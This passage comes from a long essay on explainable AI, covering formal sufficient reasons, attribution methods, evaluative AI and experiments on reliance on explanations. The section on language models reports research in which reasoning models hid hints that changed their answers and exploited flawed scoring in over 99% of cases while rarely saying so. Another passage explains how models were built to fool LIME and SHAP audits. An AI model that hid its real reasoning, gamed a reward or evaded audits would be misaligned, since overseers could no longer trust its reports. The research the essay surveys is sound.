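Marques-Silva gives a simple procedure for finding a minimal reason, which is to start with all the features and try to drop them one at a time. The credit example has only two. If we try utilisation first, we can drop it, because with the late payment on record the output is 0 at any level of utilisation. We can't then drop the late payment too, because with neither feature fixed, the customer could pass both tests and get 1. The late payment is therefore a sufficient reason by itself. Trying the features in the opposite order gives high utilisation as the reason instead.

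The applicant could not have learned this from the attributions of −0.5. If each test passed added half a point, or if passing either test were enough, only the two problems together would guarantee an output of 0, so the only sufficient reason would contain both. Under the bank's actual rule, either problem alone guarantees a 0, so fixing only one cannot help.

Yet an applicant could easily misread it. Suppose the letter gives only one reason: "Your late payment was enough for us to refuse." This is provably true, but many people would take it to mean that clearing the late payment will get them the increase. To prevent this, the bank would have to list both reasons or say what would change the result. Researchers use the term "contrastive reason" for a set of features whose change can alter the output. Each minimal contrastive reason must include at least one feature from every minimal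 sufficient reason, which is why the applicant has to fix both problems.

Sufficient reasons also show that readable models can mislead. Marques-Silva analyses a decision tree for positions in noughts and crosses. To classify one position, the tree checks five squares, but the contents of two of them guarantee the output. Someone reading the path would think that all five mattered. Researchers have proved that the number of unnecessary features in such a path can grow without limit as the total number of features grows.

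The guarantee takes a lot of computation because each attempt to drop a feature requires a proof covering every combination of values the free features could take. With 20 yes-or-no features free, there are more than a million combinations. Specialised programs called solvers can often avoid checking each one. Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva note in *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models* (2018) that the number of solver calls needed for one minimal reason grows only in proportion to the number of features. However, each call may involve an NP-hard problem, and no known method solves such problems quickly in every case.

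Finding the smallest possible reason is harder still. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló et al., 2020) proved that this is NP-complete even for decision trees. For neural networks with several layers, it is complete for Σ₂ᵖ, a class that computer scientists believe is harder than NP. Marques-Silva replies that solvers routinely handle very large problems that are hard in theory, but he conceded in 2022 that the methods for neural networks were not efficient at large scale.

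These methods have since become faster. *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) tested a new one on small image classifiers. For a classifier that recognises traffic signs, the previous best method took 185 seconds per explanation. The new one took about 7 seconds, or 138 seconds with a final step to ensure the explanation was minimal. But the average explanation contained 322 features, far more than a person can take in. Its guarantee also covered only tiny changes, of at most 0.01 to each input value, so a larger change elsewhere in the picture could still alter the output.

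Relaxing the guarantee can make reasons shorter. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) studies a version in which the features in S need to preserve the output only with probability δ or higher. If the bank refuses 90% of customers and δ is 0.9, the empty set counts as a sufficient reason for a refusal, and the applicant learns nothing about their own case. Setting δ at 0.9 also allows exceptions in up to a tenth of cases, the error rate that Rudin refuses to accept. The relaxation can also make computation harder, since finding a minimal reason for a decision tree's output is quick under the strict definition but NP-hard under the relaxed one.

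### Methods that disagree or hide the real basis

Attribution methods such as LIME and SHAP give no such guarantee, and they often disagree about the same case. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna et al., 2022) found that 84% of the data scientists interviewed had run into such disagreements in their daily work. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposed training models so that the methods agree more. That would spare practitioners some confusion, but it wouldn't show that the explanations are accurate. If two methods both gave our applicant −0.5 and −0.5, they would agree perfectly and be just as misleading.

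Marques-Silva sees disagreement as less of a problem, because a decision can have several sufficient reasons. A letter naming utilisation and another naming the late payment would both be right. But this defence works only for explanations that carry a guarantee. Marques-Silva himself complains that informal methods can produce an explanation that fits both an approved loan and a refused one.

A company can exploit disagreement between explanation methods. In a December 2023 blog post, Jessica Hullman described a talk by the computer scientist Ulrike von Luxburg about lenders who do not want to help applicants change the result. Such a lender could choose the method that revealed least, and the explanation would still be faithful by some definition. Von Luxburg concluded that laws guaranteeing a right to an explanation do not address this problem.

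Slack, Hilgard and colleagues had already shown a more direct form of deception in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020). LIME and SHAP feed a model altered inputs, many of which look unlike any real person's data. The researchers trained a detector to spot these inputs, then built models that used race for real cases and a harmless feature whenever the detector recognised an altered one. The explanations mostly pointed to the harmless feature. This trick would not work on a model that outsiders could read in full, which supports Rudin's approach.

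Feature attributions can mislead even when used honestly. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2024), Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues considered methods, including SHAP, whose attributions sum to the difference between the model's output and a baseline, and add together when models are added together. They proved that for sufficiently flexible models, these attributions can be no better than random guessing at showing how the output responds to a change in a feature.

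The credit example shows what the attributions lose. Compare the refused applicant with the customer who passes both tests, and separate the effect of each problem alone from the extra effect of having both:

| Rule | High utilisation alone | Late payment alone | Extra effect of having both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both tests are required | −1 | −1 | +1 |
| Each test passed adds half a point | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
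| Either test is enough | 0 | 0 | −1 |

Each row adds up to −1, the full difference between the two customers. The Shapley calculation splits the last column equally between the two features, so every row becomes −0.5 and −0.5. Reporting all three numbers would let the reader tell the rules apart. Von Luxburg's talk covered a result of this kind, in which attributions recover a model exactly if they include all the interactions it uses. But the number of possible terms roughly doubles with every feature, from three for two features to more than a billion for 30, so the full account is readable only for models simple enough that people hardly need it.

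### What language models leave out

No current formal method can produce a sufficient reason for a large language model's answer, so researchers test self-explanations by experiment. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) does this for reasoning models, which write out a line of reasoning before they answer. Many users take this text as an account of how the model reached its answer.

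The researchers gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a statement that a Stanford professor favoured a certain option, or what looked like leaked information about the correct one. If adding the hint switched a model's answer to the hinted option, the hint had evidently influenced it, and the researchers checked whether the written reasoning acknowledged the hint. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Claude's unfaithful accounts were on average longer than its faithful ones, so the omissions were not merely a result of brevity.

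More training on getting the right answer raised the rate of acknowledgement at first, but the rate soon levelled off, at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on another. The team also trained models in six artificial settings where a flaw in the scoring rewarded wrong answers. The models learned to exploit the flaw in over 99% of cases, but in five of the six settings they mentioned it less than 2% of the time.

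These figures measure one kind of omission, failing to acknowledge a hint, and do not show whether the models described the rest of their reasoning accurately. Both models date from early 2025, so the rates may not hold for later ones. Still, the figures are strong evidence against accepting a self-explanation just because it is detailed and coherent. The researchers thought that reading a model's reasoning could help developers notice bad behaviour but could not show that there was none.

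Rudin's remedy is little help here because no readable model can replace the language model. Developers could follow Jacovi and Goldberg and measure how faithful self-explanations are for a particular task. A hospital might learn, for example, that a model usually mentions a patient's test results when they affect its answer, but seldom mentions a suggestion in the doctor's question when that affects it. This would be useful, but the doctor still wouldn't know whether a particular explanation was faithful.

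### Where questions still fit

Putting accuracy first still leaves room for questioning. Bilodeau and colleagues found that once someone has specified what they want to know about a model, running it repeatedly can give a better answer than elaborate attribution methods. Our applicant learned this way that clearing the late payment alone would not help.

A solver can also list sufficient reasons one after another, so an applicant who found the first unhelpful could ask for another. Marques-Silva says that going through the possible explanations this way is often practical. The applicant's requests would determine which true statements they see, and each statement would have a proof.

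Readable models make some questions easier to ask. An applicant who could see the bank's two tests could work out the effect of any change without the bank's help. They could also see that the utilisation test doesn't account for a house move, and object to that. Rudin doubts that counterfactual explanations of a black box are enough for this, because people often have to weigh facts that are missing from the database. Neither a counterfactual nor the rule itself shows how much weight to give the house move, but the rule lets the applicant and the bank's staff see exactly what they are arguing about.

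The two approaches conflict most over self-explanations. Supporters of dialogue would let users ask a language model for further reasons and judge the replies. On the stricter view, each reply is another self-explanation and needs the same testing as the first.

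## The case for giving users evidence instead of explanations

A third group thinks better explanations, whether more interactive or more accurate, are the wrong aim. A doctor using a diagnostic tool wants to know what is wrong with the patient, but an explanation of the tool's output is mostly about the tool. These researchers would rather give the doctor evidence about the patient, or a quick way to check the tool's answer.

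### Evidence for and against each diagnosis

In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023), Miller compares two friends who give advice. Bluster always tells you what to do and then why, even when unsure. Prudence asks what you are thinking of doing and gives you evidence for and against it, but never an answer. When Miller described them in a talk, only three of more than 100 people preferred Bluster. He thinks most AI decision tools behave like Bluster, and proposes an alternative called evaluative AI, which works as follows:

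1. The tool narrows the possibilities to a few plausible ones, without recommending any of them.
2. The user picks one to consider.
3. The tool shows the evidence for it and the evidence against it.
4. The user moves on to other possibilities, or compares two, for as long as they like.
5. The user decides.

The main novelty is giving users evidence against each possible answer. An explanation of why a tool chose one answer over others usually supports that answer and counts against the rest. Miller cites a study of trainee anaesthetists in which those who fixated on their first idea did poorly, and those who kept every option open did little better. The trainees who made the best decisions formed an early hypothesis and then looked for evidence against it.

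Miller's example is a tool for diagnosing skin lesions. It narrows seven possible conditions to three, including melanoma and basal cell carcinoma. When a doctor who suspects carcinoma selects it, the tool shows the evidence for and against that diagnosis. The lesion's position on the back, its colour, the scarring and occasional bleeding support it, while the asymmetric shape, itchiness and recent change of colour count against it. The doctor might then look at the evidence for melanoma before deciding. *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) describes a working tool of this kind.

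Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, put numbers on the evidence using a measure called the weight of evidence. For a hypothesis h and an observation x, it is

woe(h | x) = log [ P(x | h) / P(x | not h) ].

A positive weight supports the hypothesis and a negative one counts against it. Suppose, with invented figures, that the doctor initially gives carcinoma a 20% chance. If 40% of carcinomas bleed but only 10% of other lesions do, bleeding has a weight of log 4, or about +1.39, and raises the chance to 50%. If 10% of carcinomas itch but 30% of other lesions do, itching has a weight of about −1.10 and lowers the chance to 25%, assuming the two signs are independent within each group.

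The total weight is +0.29, so the evidence slightly favours carcinoma, but the patient probably doesn't have it because it was unlikely to begin with. The total doesn't include that starting probability, so a doctor who took a positive total to mean "probably carcinoma" would be making the same kind of mistake as the applicant who misread −0.5.

### What the experiments found

Le and colleagues asked 302 lay people to sort 12 houses into low, medium and high price bands. Everyone saw six facts about each house, and three groups received different help from a model:

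| What the group saw | Followed the model when it was wrong | Departed from the model when it was right |
|---|---|---|
| The prediction and the evidence on it | 73.9% | 17.8% |
| The same evidence, with the prediction hidden | 54.2% | 41.3% |
| The evidence on all three price bands | 53.3% | 24.4% |

The group that saw all the evidence took no longer than the others. It also did best on a score that rewards people for being confident when right and unsure when wrong.

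These results favour evaluative AI, but Le and colleagues had chosen houses so that the model was wrong about half of them. People with all the evidence followed wrong predictions 20.6 percentage points less often than people who saw predictions, but departed from right ones 6.6 points more often. If those rates held for a more accurate model, the two effects would cancel out at an accuracy of about 76%. Above that, hiding the prediction would cause more mistakes of this kind than it prevented.

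In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026), 290 lay participants judged whether a given theme was present in sets of 16 words. One group had no help, a second saw recommendations from an AI that was right 70% of the time, and a third saw recommendations with explanations. A fourth explored the evidence without a recommendation, and a fifth had both a recommendation and tools for exploring alternatives. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. Participants who explored the evidence without a recommendation took 48.5 seconds per decision on average, compared with 28.9 for those who saw only a recommendation.

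The groups did differ in how much evidence they needed before accepting that a theme was present. Benk and Miller measured this with a standard formula,

c = −½ [Z(H) + Z(F)],

where H is the share of real themes that a person accepts, F is the share of false ones, and Z converts a share into a position on the bell curve. At c = 0 a person leans neither way, and a higher value means that they demand more evidence. People without help were cautious, with c at about 1.16. A recommendation lowered it by 0.19 and a recommendation with an explanation by 0.34, while exploring the evidence alone made no significant difference.

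Benk and Miller call this drop a hidden bias and worry that it could lead a forensic analyst to accuse an innocent person. But the drop moved people closer to 0, so it could be an improvement where missing a real case is worse than a false alarm, as in cancer screening.

Recommendations may also be more useful when there is little time. Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, gave 35 medical providers 12 simulated trauma cases and asked whether each patient needed a life-saving treatment such as a blood transfusion. The providers made more correct decisions with a summary of the patient's information plus a recommendation than with no AI, even though some recommendations were wrong. A summary alone didn't significantly improve their decisions. But the two kinds of help didn't differ significantly from each other, so the study doesn't show that adding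 the recommendation helped. The summaries also didn't set out the case for and against each treatment. Miller himself recommends evaluative AI only for people who have time to explore.

Evidence can mislead too. In the study by Le and colleagues, the evidence for one house pointed to a medium price and all the participants chose medium, but the true price was high. The tool also selects what people see. If it drops the correct diagnosis when it narrows seven conditions to three, users may never discover the mistake from the evidence on the remaining three. Users therefore need a way to question the evidence. Le and colleagues suggest letting a doctor give no weight to an irrelevant feature, such as dense hair around a lesion. *Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI* (2026) proposes letting users contest any piece of evidence or the ranking of the hypotheses. This brings evaluative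 AI close to the view that explanations should be open to correction.

### Answers that a person can check

Fok and Weld (2023) argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that an explanation helps someone decide whether to follow an AI's advice only to the extent that it lets them verify the answer.

Fok and Weld's main example is a maze. An AI reports that there is a way through, and the user has to decide whether to believe it. Without an explanation, the user would have to solve the maze. If the AI draws its route, the user can trace it, and if it never crosses a wall, the answer is right. This works even if the explanation isn't faithful to how the AI found the route. They compare this to NP-complete problems, where finding a solution can take a very long time but checking one is quick.

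Even an inaccurate AI can be useful if its answers are easy to check. Fok and Weld imagine a person who classifies 80% of images correctly and an AI that gets only 10% right. If the person can always tell when the AI is right, they can accept its answer in those cases and classify the other 90% themselves. Together they get 10% + 0.8 × 90% = 82% right.

A medical risk score is harder to check. Suppose a tool puts a patient's risk of sepsis at 30%, and a feature attribution assigns 12 of those percentage points to a blood test and 8 to the patient's age. The doctor can confirm the test result and the age, but neither shows that 30% is right. The patient's outcome wouldn't show it either, because a patient with a 30% risk may or may not develop sepsis. The doctor would need the records of many similar patients, and could use those without the attribution.

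An attribution can sometimes expose a bad answer, as when a lung cancer model relies on a mark outside the lung. Fok and Weld think such obvious faults are rare, since models often make mistakes for reasons that look sensible. A model can also be right for a bad reason, in which case a doctor may reject a correct answer.

Fok and Weld compiled 29 experimental results to support their claim. In all five where they judged that the explanation let people verify the AI's answer, people and AI together did better than either alone. This happened in only three of the other 24, and in those three, recommendations and confidence scores were enough without explanations. The pattern is clear, but it depends on Fok and Weld's own judgment of which explanations allowed verification. All five successes also involved mazes or question answering, which have definite answers, so the task may matter more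 than the explanation.

Explanations can also take attention away from checking. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) describes an eye-tracking experiment in which explanations drew participants' gaze away from the shift plan they were supposed to judge. Participants accepted about as much of the AI's advice with explanations as without them.

Even with a maze, people can only confirm that there is a way out, because a route that hits a wall doesn't rule out others. If people want to know which of three exits is closest, Fok and Weld expect that showing them a route to one exit would help very little, but that showing them the shortest route to each exit would help. This is Miller's idea in a form that people can partly check, although they would still have to trust that each route was the shortest.

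### Arguments from a language model

Nobody can check a language model's explanation of itself by following it step by step. *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves* (Sarkar, 2024) proposes calling such text an "exoplanation" instead of an explanation, because it comes from outside the process it appears to describe.

Sarkar recalls the New York lawyers who submitted a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had made up. They had tried to check by asking ChatGPT whether one of the cases was real, and it replied that the case was real and appeared in legal databases.

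Sarkar still sees a use for exoplanations. When a user asks for an explanation, he wants the system to say that it cannot explain its own behaviour, then give arguments for and against its answer to help the user think. He cites an experiment in which people judged logic more accurately when the AI framed its explanations as questions, but he did not test his own proposal.

The arguments would come from the same model as the answer and could be just as wrong. Arguments about whether a made-up case existed would not have helped the lawyers much, but searching a legal database would have. Sarkar also recommends outside checks, including links to sources. If a model writes a spreadsheet formula, he would have the explanation cover what the formula does, which the user can test, and leave out how the model produced it.

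The disclaimer may also be too sweeping. The reasoning models Anthropic tested sometimes acknowledged a hint that had changed their answer. These acknowledgments were too rare for users to rely on, but a developer looking for faults could still learn something from them.

### Certifying the system

*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026), a position paper with more than 40 contributors, proposes replacing post-hoc explanations of complex models with verification by experts. It repeats Rudin's point that if a simpler model used to explain a black box matched it completely, one of the two would be unnecessary. If the simpler model doesn't match, the paper argues, someone has to explain how the two are related, which takes a third model, then a fourth, and so on indefinitely.

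The second half of this argument is unconvincing. The linear approximation of the bank's rule has three numbers, and nobody needs another model to understand them. The applicant needs to know where the approximation differs from the rule, and a developer can find that out by running both on the same cases.

The practical proposal doesn't depend on the dilemma. Experts in each field would test a system's outputs against established knowledge and real outcomes, certify its performance under controlled conditions, and keep records of its accuracy. Ordinary users would rely on those experts, just as patients take prescribed drugs without knowing how they work. Afroogh and colleagues call this "interactive AI", but its purpose is to verify outputs, not explain them. They also reject the compromise of having experts approve explanations, because approval cannot make an unfaithful explanation true.

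Certification could keep a bad model out of use, which no explanation does by itself. But it mostly concerns performance across many cases. A drug can pass its trials and still be wrong for a particular patient. Similarly, a certificate for the bank's model might give its error rate, but the applicant whose utilisation was high because of a house move would not learn whether their refusal was one of the errors. An expert could review every refusal, but that would use much of the time the model was supposed to save.

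### People who still need explanations

That applicant wants to know what to dispute in a decision the bank has already made, not whether to follow an AI's advice. Evidence about their finances may not tell them that. Suppose the bank lists a steady income as evidence that they will repay and high credit utilisation as evidence that they won't. They might send proof of a pay rise, although the rule never uses income. To challenge the refusal, they need to know its actual grounds, so here the explanation has to be faithful. Miller, like Fok and Weld, limits his argument to people making decisions with AI support, and accepts that explanations have other uses, such as auditing.

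Biecek and Samek (2024), in *Explain to Question not to Justify*, focus on those other uses. They divide the field into two cultures. "BLUE XAI" gives customers and patients simple explanations, for reasons of trust, ethics or law. "RED XAI", which they want much more of, gives developers detailed and faithful explanations for exploring and debugging models. Like the critics of explanation, they doubt that all users want explanations or can understand them. But they also reject the idea of a single true explanation and, like supporters of dialogue, see explaining as an interactive process.

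They want developers to examine a model with several methods at once, since each shows a different aspect of it. For a model that estimates footballers' market value, they show four views that together clarify the role of a player's age. On this account, two methods that give different results may be describing different aspects of the model. The developer still has to know which aspect each method describes.

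Biecek and Samek call for explaining black boxes in high-stakes decisions, a practice Rudin wants to stop. They want explanations that expose a model's faults, and they read her as objecting to explanations that reassure people about a bad model. They would examine "readable" models in the same way, because they think a model with as few as ten parameters can be hard to analyse.

The bank's developers could use this approach to look for faults in their model, but no method would show them the house move, because it isn't in the data. The applicant knows about the move but can't tell that it matters if only developers see the explanations.

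## Whether people notice a wrong explanation

A bank that tells applicants why it refused them lets them object, but it also exposes them to any mistakes in the explanation. Some researchers think this can do more harm than good. No developer can get every explanation right, so some applicants will receive wrong ones. Many of them won't notice, because a wrong explanation often reads like a right one. They will feel more confident than they would have with no explanation, and will act on the wrong one. If that harms them enough, the bank should have refused them without giving reasons.

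*Expose Uncertainty, Instill Distrust, Avoid Explanations* (2021) proposed an ethical guideline that interfaces should not give explanations that increase users' confidence or trust in an AI's results, because a reasonably phrased explanation is likely to make those results seem less uncertain. It still described better explanation methods as useful for auditing, regulating and certifying AI systems.

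People can become more confident in an AI even when they don't understand its explanation. *Explainability Pitfalls* (2021) describes a study in which people watched videos of robots fetching food for trapped space explorers. One robot explained its actions only with numbers. Participants with a background in AI associated the numbers with logical thinking, even when they couldn't fully make sense of them. Participants without that background reasoned that the robot must be intelligent if they couldn't understand its numbers.

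### The harms that critics expect

*Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (Martens, Shmueli and colleagues, 2026) lists seven faults that an explanation can have and seven harms that can follow. In one example, a model predicts that a defendant is unlikely to reoffend. The judge reads that the most important features were unstable employment, a lack of community support and a criminal record, assumes that they counted against the defendant, and throws out a plea agreement. The explanation identified which features mattered, but not whether they raised or lowered the predicted risk.

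Some of the harms would occur even if the reader checked every word. Martens and colleagues imagine a bank writing to tell a refused applicant that they would have got the loan if they had earned more, spent ten more years in their job and asked to borrow much less. Everything in the letter is true, so the applicant cannot find an error in it, but the bank chose not to mention that it would have approved the same application from a man.

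Accurate and complete explanations can also cause harm. A credit card company that explains why it flagged a payment as fraud also teaches fraudsters what to avoid. Explanations can reveal private information about the people whose data trained the model. They also cost money. Explaining 100 million transactions a day at one cent each would cost the company $1 million a day, mostly for payments that raised no concern.

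An explanation can also lead people to reject good advice. For example, a credit officer who is given 20 feature attributions and doesn't understand them might ignore a model that would have improved the bank's lending. Researchers call rejecting correct AI advice under-reliance, and following incorrect AI advice over-reliance.

Martens and colleagues conclude that a poor explanation could do more harm than a prediction with no explanation. They show how this could happen using only hypothetical examples, and they call for research on how common and serious each fault and harm is.

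### Wrong advice with reasons attached

Most of the relevant experiments test whether people follow wrong advice when it comes with an explanation. They don't directly test whether people notice a wrong explanation, because an explanation of bad advice can accurately describe how the model went wrong. But if explanations helped people spot a model's mistakes, people who saw explanations would follow wrong advice less often.

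Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AI Knows Best?*, found the opposite for written reasons. They asked 47 trained tutors and 48 people recruited online to judge whether a tutor had praised a student effectively. GPT-4 supplied verdicts, of which 80% were right. Some versions of the task added written reasons, highlighted the relevant phrases, or did both. Averaged over all 95 participants, the results for the items on which GPT-4 was wrong were as follows:

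| Help from GPT-4 | Participants' judgments that were also wrong |
|---|---|
| None | 53% |
| Verdict alone | 71% |
| Verdict and highlighting | 72% |
| Verdict and written reasons | 77% |
| Verdict, highlighting and written reasons | 78% |

The verdict itself raised the error rate by 18 percentage points. Written reasons raised it by another six or seven, a statistically significant effect, while highlighting made no significant difference. Chen and colleagues made the first five verdicts in each condition correct so that people wouldn't lose confidence in the AI, and this may have made them less watchful later.

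Written reasons also made participants less likely to reject correct verdicts. The two effects roughly cancelled out, and overall accuracy didn't change significantly. The main measurable drawback was that judgments took longer, with tutors spending about 10 seconds on each when they saw written reasons and six when they saw the verdict alone.

The tutors' experience protected them only partly. They followed wrong verdicts less often than the other participants, but they also overrode more correct ones and were slightly less accurate overall, at 71% compared with 75%.

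Two other studies of language models had similar results. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) reports that explanations increased reliance on wrong predictions at least as much as on right ones, without meaningfully improving accuracy. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Sunnie Kim and colleagues, 2025) found that explanations made people rely more on a model's answers, including the wrong ones.

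*The Persuasion Paradox* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) separated the effect of an AI's explanation from the effect of its advice. In the study, 27 students worked on visual puzzles, each a grid of nine panels with one missing. They first chose an answer on their own. They could change it after seeing the AI's answer, and again after seeing an explanation, which was either a heatmap or a text written by a language model.

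Seeing the AI's answer raised the students' accuracy from 37.0% to 49.8%. After they read the explanation, accuracy was 48.8%, but average confidence rose from 3.61 to 3.81 on a five-point scale. In a separate analysis of the cases where the AI was wrong, the students were right 33.67% of the time both before and after the explanation. The explanations made people more confident, as the critics expect, but didn't make their answers noticeably worse. With so few participants, the experiment could have missed a small effect.

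Explanations looked worse in a second experiment. Cohen and colleagues divided 100 students into five groups of 20 and gave them ten puzzles, with the AI wrong on four. They measured error recovery, the share of the AI's mistakes that students rejected in favour of the right answer. Students who saw a language model's explanation recovered from 13 of 80 mistakes (16.2%), while those who saw the probability the model gave each option recovered from 30 of 80 (37.5%).

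The revised version of the paper, retitled *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, reports that differences in recovery across the conditions were not statistically significant (p = .055, just above the usual threshold of .05). The first version had called these differences highly significant and concluded that explanations substantially suppressed recovery. But it printed the same test statistic for recovery as for accuracy, which suggests a mistake.

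Even a significant result would not have shown whether an explanation is worse than none, because the comparison was with a display of probabilities. Students who saw explanations got 57.0% of the puzzles right, slightly more than the 53.5% for students who saw only the AI's answer. The experiment gives designers a reason to consider showing probabilities, but no reason to think these explanations did harm.

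### Right advice for the wrong reasons

An AI can also give correct advice with a wrong explanation. It might identify a bird correctly but point to a marking that the species doesn't have. In *The Impact of Imperfect XAI on Human-AI Decision-Making*, Morrison, Spitzer and colleagues (2023) noted that few studies had allowed for this. They had 136 people identify birds from photographs, first alone and then with an AI's advice and explanation. Each participant saw both correct and incorrect explanations, worded with different degrees of assertiveness. Some got explanations in words and others got example pictures.

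The incorrect explanations could deceive people who had no prior knowledge of birds. But noticing the error doesn't always help when the AI has identified the bird correctly. Someone who notices it may reject the identification too, and a study that counts only correct decisions would then score them lower than someone who missed the error and accepted the identification.

That person may still have learned something false. *Don't Be Fooled* (Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 160 people who classified buildings by architectural style. The experiment compared no help, AI advice alone, advice with correct explanations, and advice with incorrect ones. Participants then classified buildings without the AI.

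People who saw incorrect explanations did worse at the task once they were on their own, and they had picked up flawed ways of telling the styles apart. Spitzer and colleagues call this a misinformation effect. People and the AI also did worse together when the explanations were incorrect, even though the AI's advice was correct.

This is the strongest evidence for the objection, because the explanations did harm even though the advice was right. It also shows why such harm can go undetected. If the bank's system refuses the right customers but wrongly gives low income as the reason, nobody has cause to investigate, because the refusals are correct. A loan officer who saw those explanations and later assesses applications by hand may give income too much weight.

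Loan officers may be harder to mislead than participants classifying unfamiliar buildings. But people don't always treat a bad reason as a warning. Chen and colleagues describe an earlier study in which most participants who saw a flawed explanation of a correct answer tried to reconcile the two rather than immediately doubting the answer. Reconciling them can also lead people to accept the explanation's mistake.

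A language model can also produce false explanations meant to persuade. *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025) found that deceptive explanations changed people's beliefs about misinformation more often than honest ones did.

### Looking for a planted error

In these experiments, people may have missed errors because they weren't looking for them. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) asked fifty people, recruited through announcements in university classes, to find the faulty step in a solution or say that there was none. They had GPT-5 solve arithmetic, factual and logic problems and set out its reasoning in six formats. They then planted a single error in some of the solutions, either a wrong calculation or a false premise.

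| How the reasoning was set out | Found the planted error | Reported an error in a correct solution | Preferred overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain step-by-step reasoning | 95.5% | 7.7% | 22% |
| Smaller problems solved in order | 90.5% | 20.8% | 22% |
| The majority answer from several attempts | 73.2% | 12.5% | 0% |
| A direct answer | 60.0% | 12.5% | 6% |
| A plan, then the solution | 57.1% | 19.2% | 26% |
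| A general template, then the solution | 52.2% | 17.4% | 14% |

People who were looking for an error found it more than half the time in every format, and nearly always in the best one. So people can spot errors in explanations, but this test was easy. The solutions averaged about four steps, none had more than one planted error, and the participants knew there might be one. Someone reading an explanation at work has other things to do and no reason to expect a mistake in that particular one.

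Participants' preferences were a poor guide to which format worked best. More people preferred the plan than any other format, yet they found only 57.1% of its errors. Lim and colleagues also stress that participants most often chose the format with smaller problems as the best for locating errors, even though it produced the most false alarms. This criticism is a little unfair, because that format came second for finding real errors.

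The percentages make the differences between formats look more certain than they are. Each participant judged each format only once for errors, so the two error rates in each row are based on at most 50 judgments combined. Two false alarms in 26 judgments and five in 24 would produce the lowest and highest false-alarm rates in the table. For the factual problems, Lim and colleagues planted errors in only two of the formats, so the formats were not tested on the same mix of problems.

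Participants could find the planted errors by redoing a sum or rereading the problem, but people cannot check many wrong explanations this way. An applicant who reads "refused because of low income" has no way to test that reason, because it fits the refusal and the rule is hidden. Lim and colleagues do not claim that the written reasoning shows how GPT-5 reached its answers, and their participants could not have found out whether it did.

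### When checking is cheap

Before 2023, most experiments had found that explanations left over-reliance on AI unchanged or made it worse. Designs that forced people to think, for example by making them wait before seeing the AI's explanation, did reduce reliance on wrong advice, but also on right advice.

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) explained these results differently. They argued that people decide whether to check an AI's answer by weighing the effort against what they stand to gain. In many earlier experiments, checking the explanation took about as much work as doing the task. For example, an AI that estimated the calories in a photographed meal explained its total by listing the calories in each ingredient. People had to estimate each ingredient themselves to check the total, so many accepted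 it.

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account in five studies, in which 731 people worked with a simulated AI to find the exit of a maze. In easy mazes, people followed wrong answers equally often with and without an explanation. In harder mazes, which took much more effort to solve alone, people followed wrong answers less often when they had an explanation. The reduction was larger when the explanation was easier to understand. People also followed wrong answers less often when they earned more money for being right.

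This is good evidence that people can use an explanation to catch a wrong answer when checking is much easier than doing the task. Higher stakes also help, but only if people have some way to check. The refused applicant may care a lot about the credit limit and still be unable to tell whether the bank's stated reason is true.

Text can sometimes be easy to check as well. Cohen and colleagues ran a third experiment with 80 students and ten logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. The AI was again wrong on four of the ten:

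| What students saw | Followed the AI when it was right | Recovered when it was wrong | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI's answer alone | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| The answer and its probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| The answer and an expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| The answer and a language model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

In the LSAT experiment, the language model's explanations helped people accept right answers and reject wrong ones. Cohen and colleagues suggest that readers can compare a verbal argument with a verbal question more easily than with a visual puzzle. But they warn that the puzzle and LSAT experiments also used different models and explanations, so they cannot say which difference mattered. The paper again gives the same test statistic for recovery and accuracy, so the recovery result should be read with caution. Even the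 students with the best support failed to recover from more than half of the AI's mistakes.

Showing the model's probabilities did little to improve accuracy on these questions, because the model often gave a very high probability to a wrong answer. Replacing every explanation with a probability, based on the visual puzzle results, would have made the LSAT students' decisions worse.

Sunnie Kim and colleagues found that noticing an inconsistency within a language model's explanation could reduce people's reliance on wrong answers. Clickable sources also reduced reliance on wrong answers, and they increased reliance on right ones.

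Sources are probably more dependable than inconsistencies for spotting a wrong explanation. A source gives users something outside the explanation to check, whereas inconsistency is a warning only when a wrong explanation happens to contradict itself. If developers train models to write more coherently without making them more accurate, users will lose that warning.

### When an explanation is worth showing

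Whether to show an explanation that may be wrong depends on how often it is wrong, how often people notice, and what is at stake. A simple calculation, with invented numbers, shows how these factors combine. Let q be the share of explanations that are wrong, g the benefit of a right one, l the loss from a wrong one that nobody notices, and d the share of wrong ones that people notice. If a wrong explanation does no harm once someone has noticed it, showing explanations is better than showing none when

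(1 − q)g > q(1 − d)l.

Suppose that 10% of explanations are wrong, each right one has a benefit of 2, and people notice 20% of the wrong ones. The average benefit is 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. If each unnoticed error causes a harm of 10, the average harm is 0.1 × 0.8 × 10 = 0.8, so the explanations are worth showing. If each causes a harm of 30, the average harm is 2.4, which exceeds the benefit, so the explanations are not worth showing.

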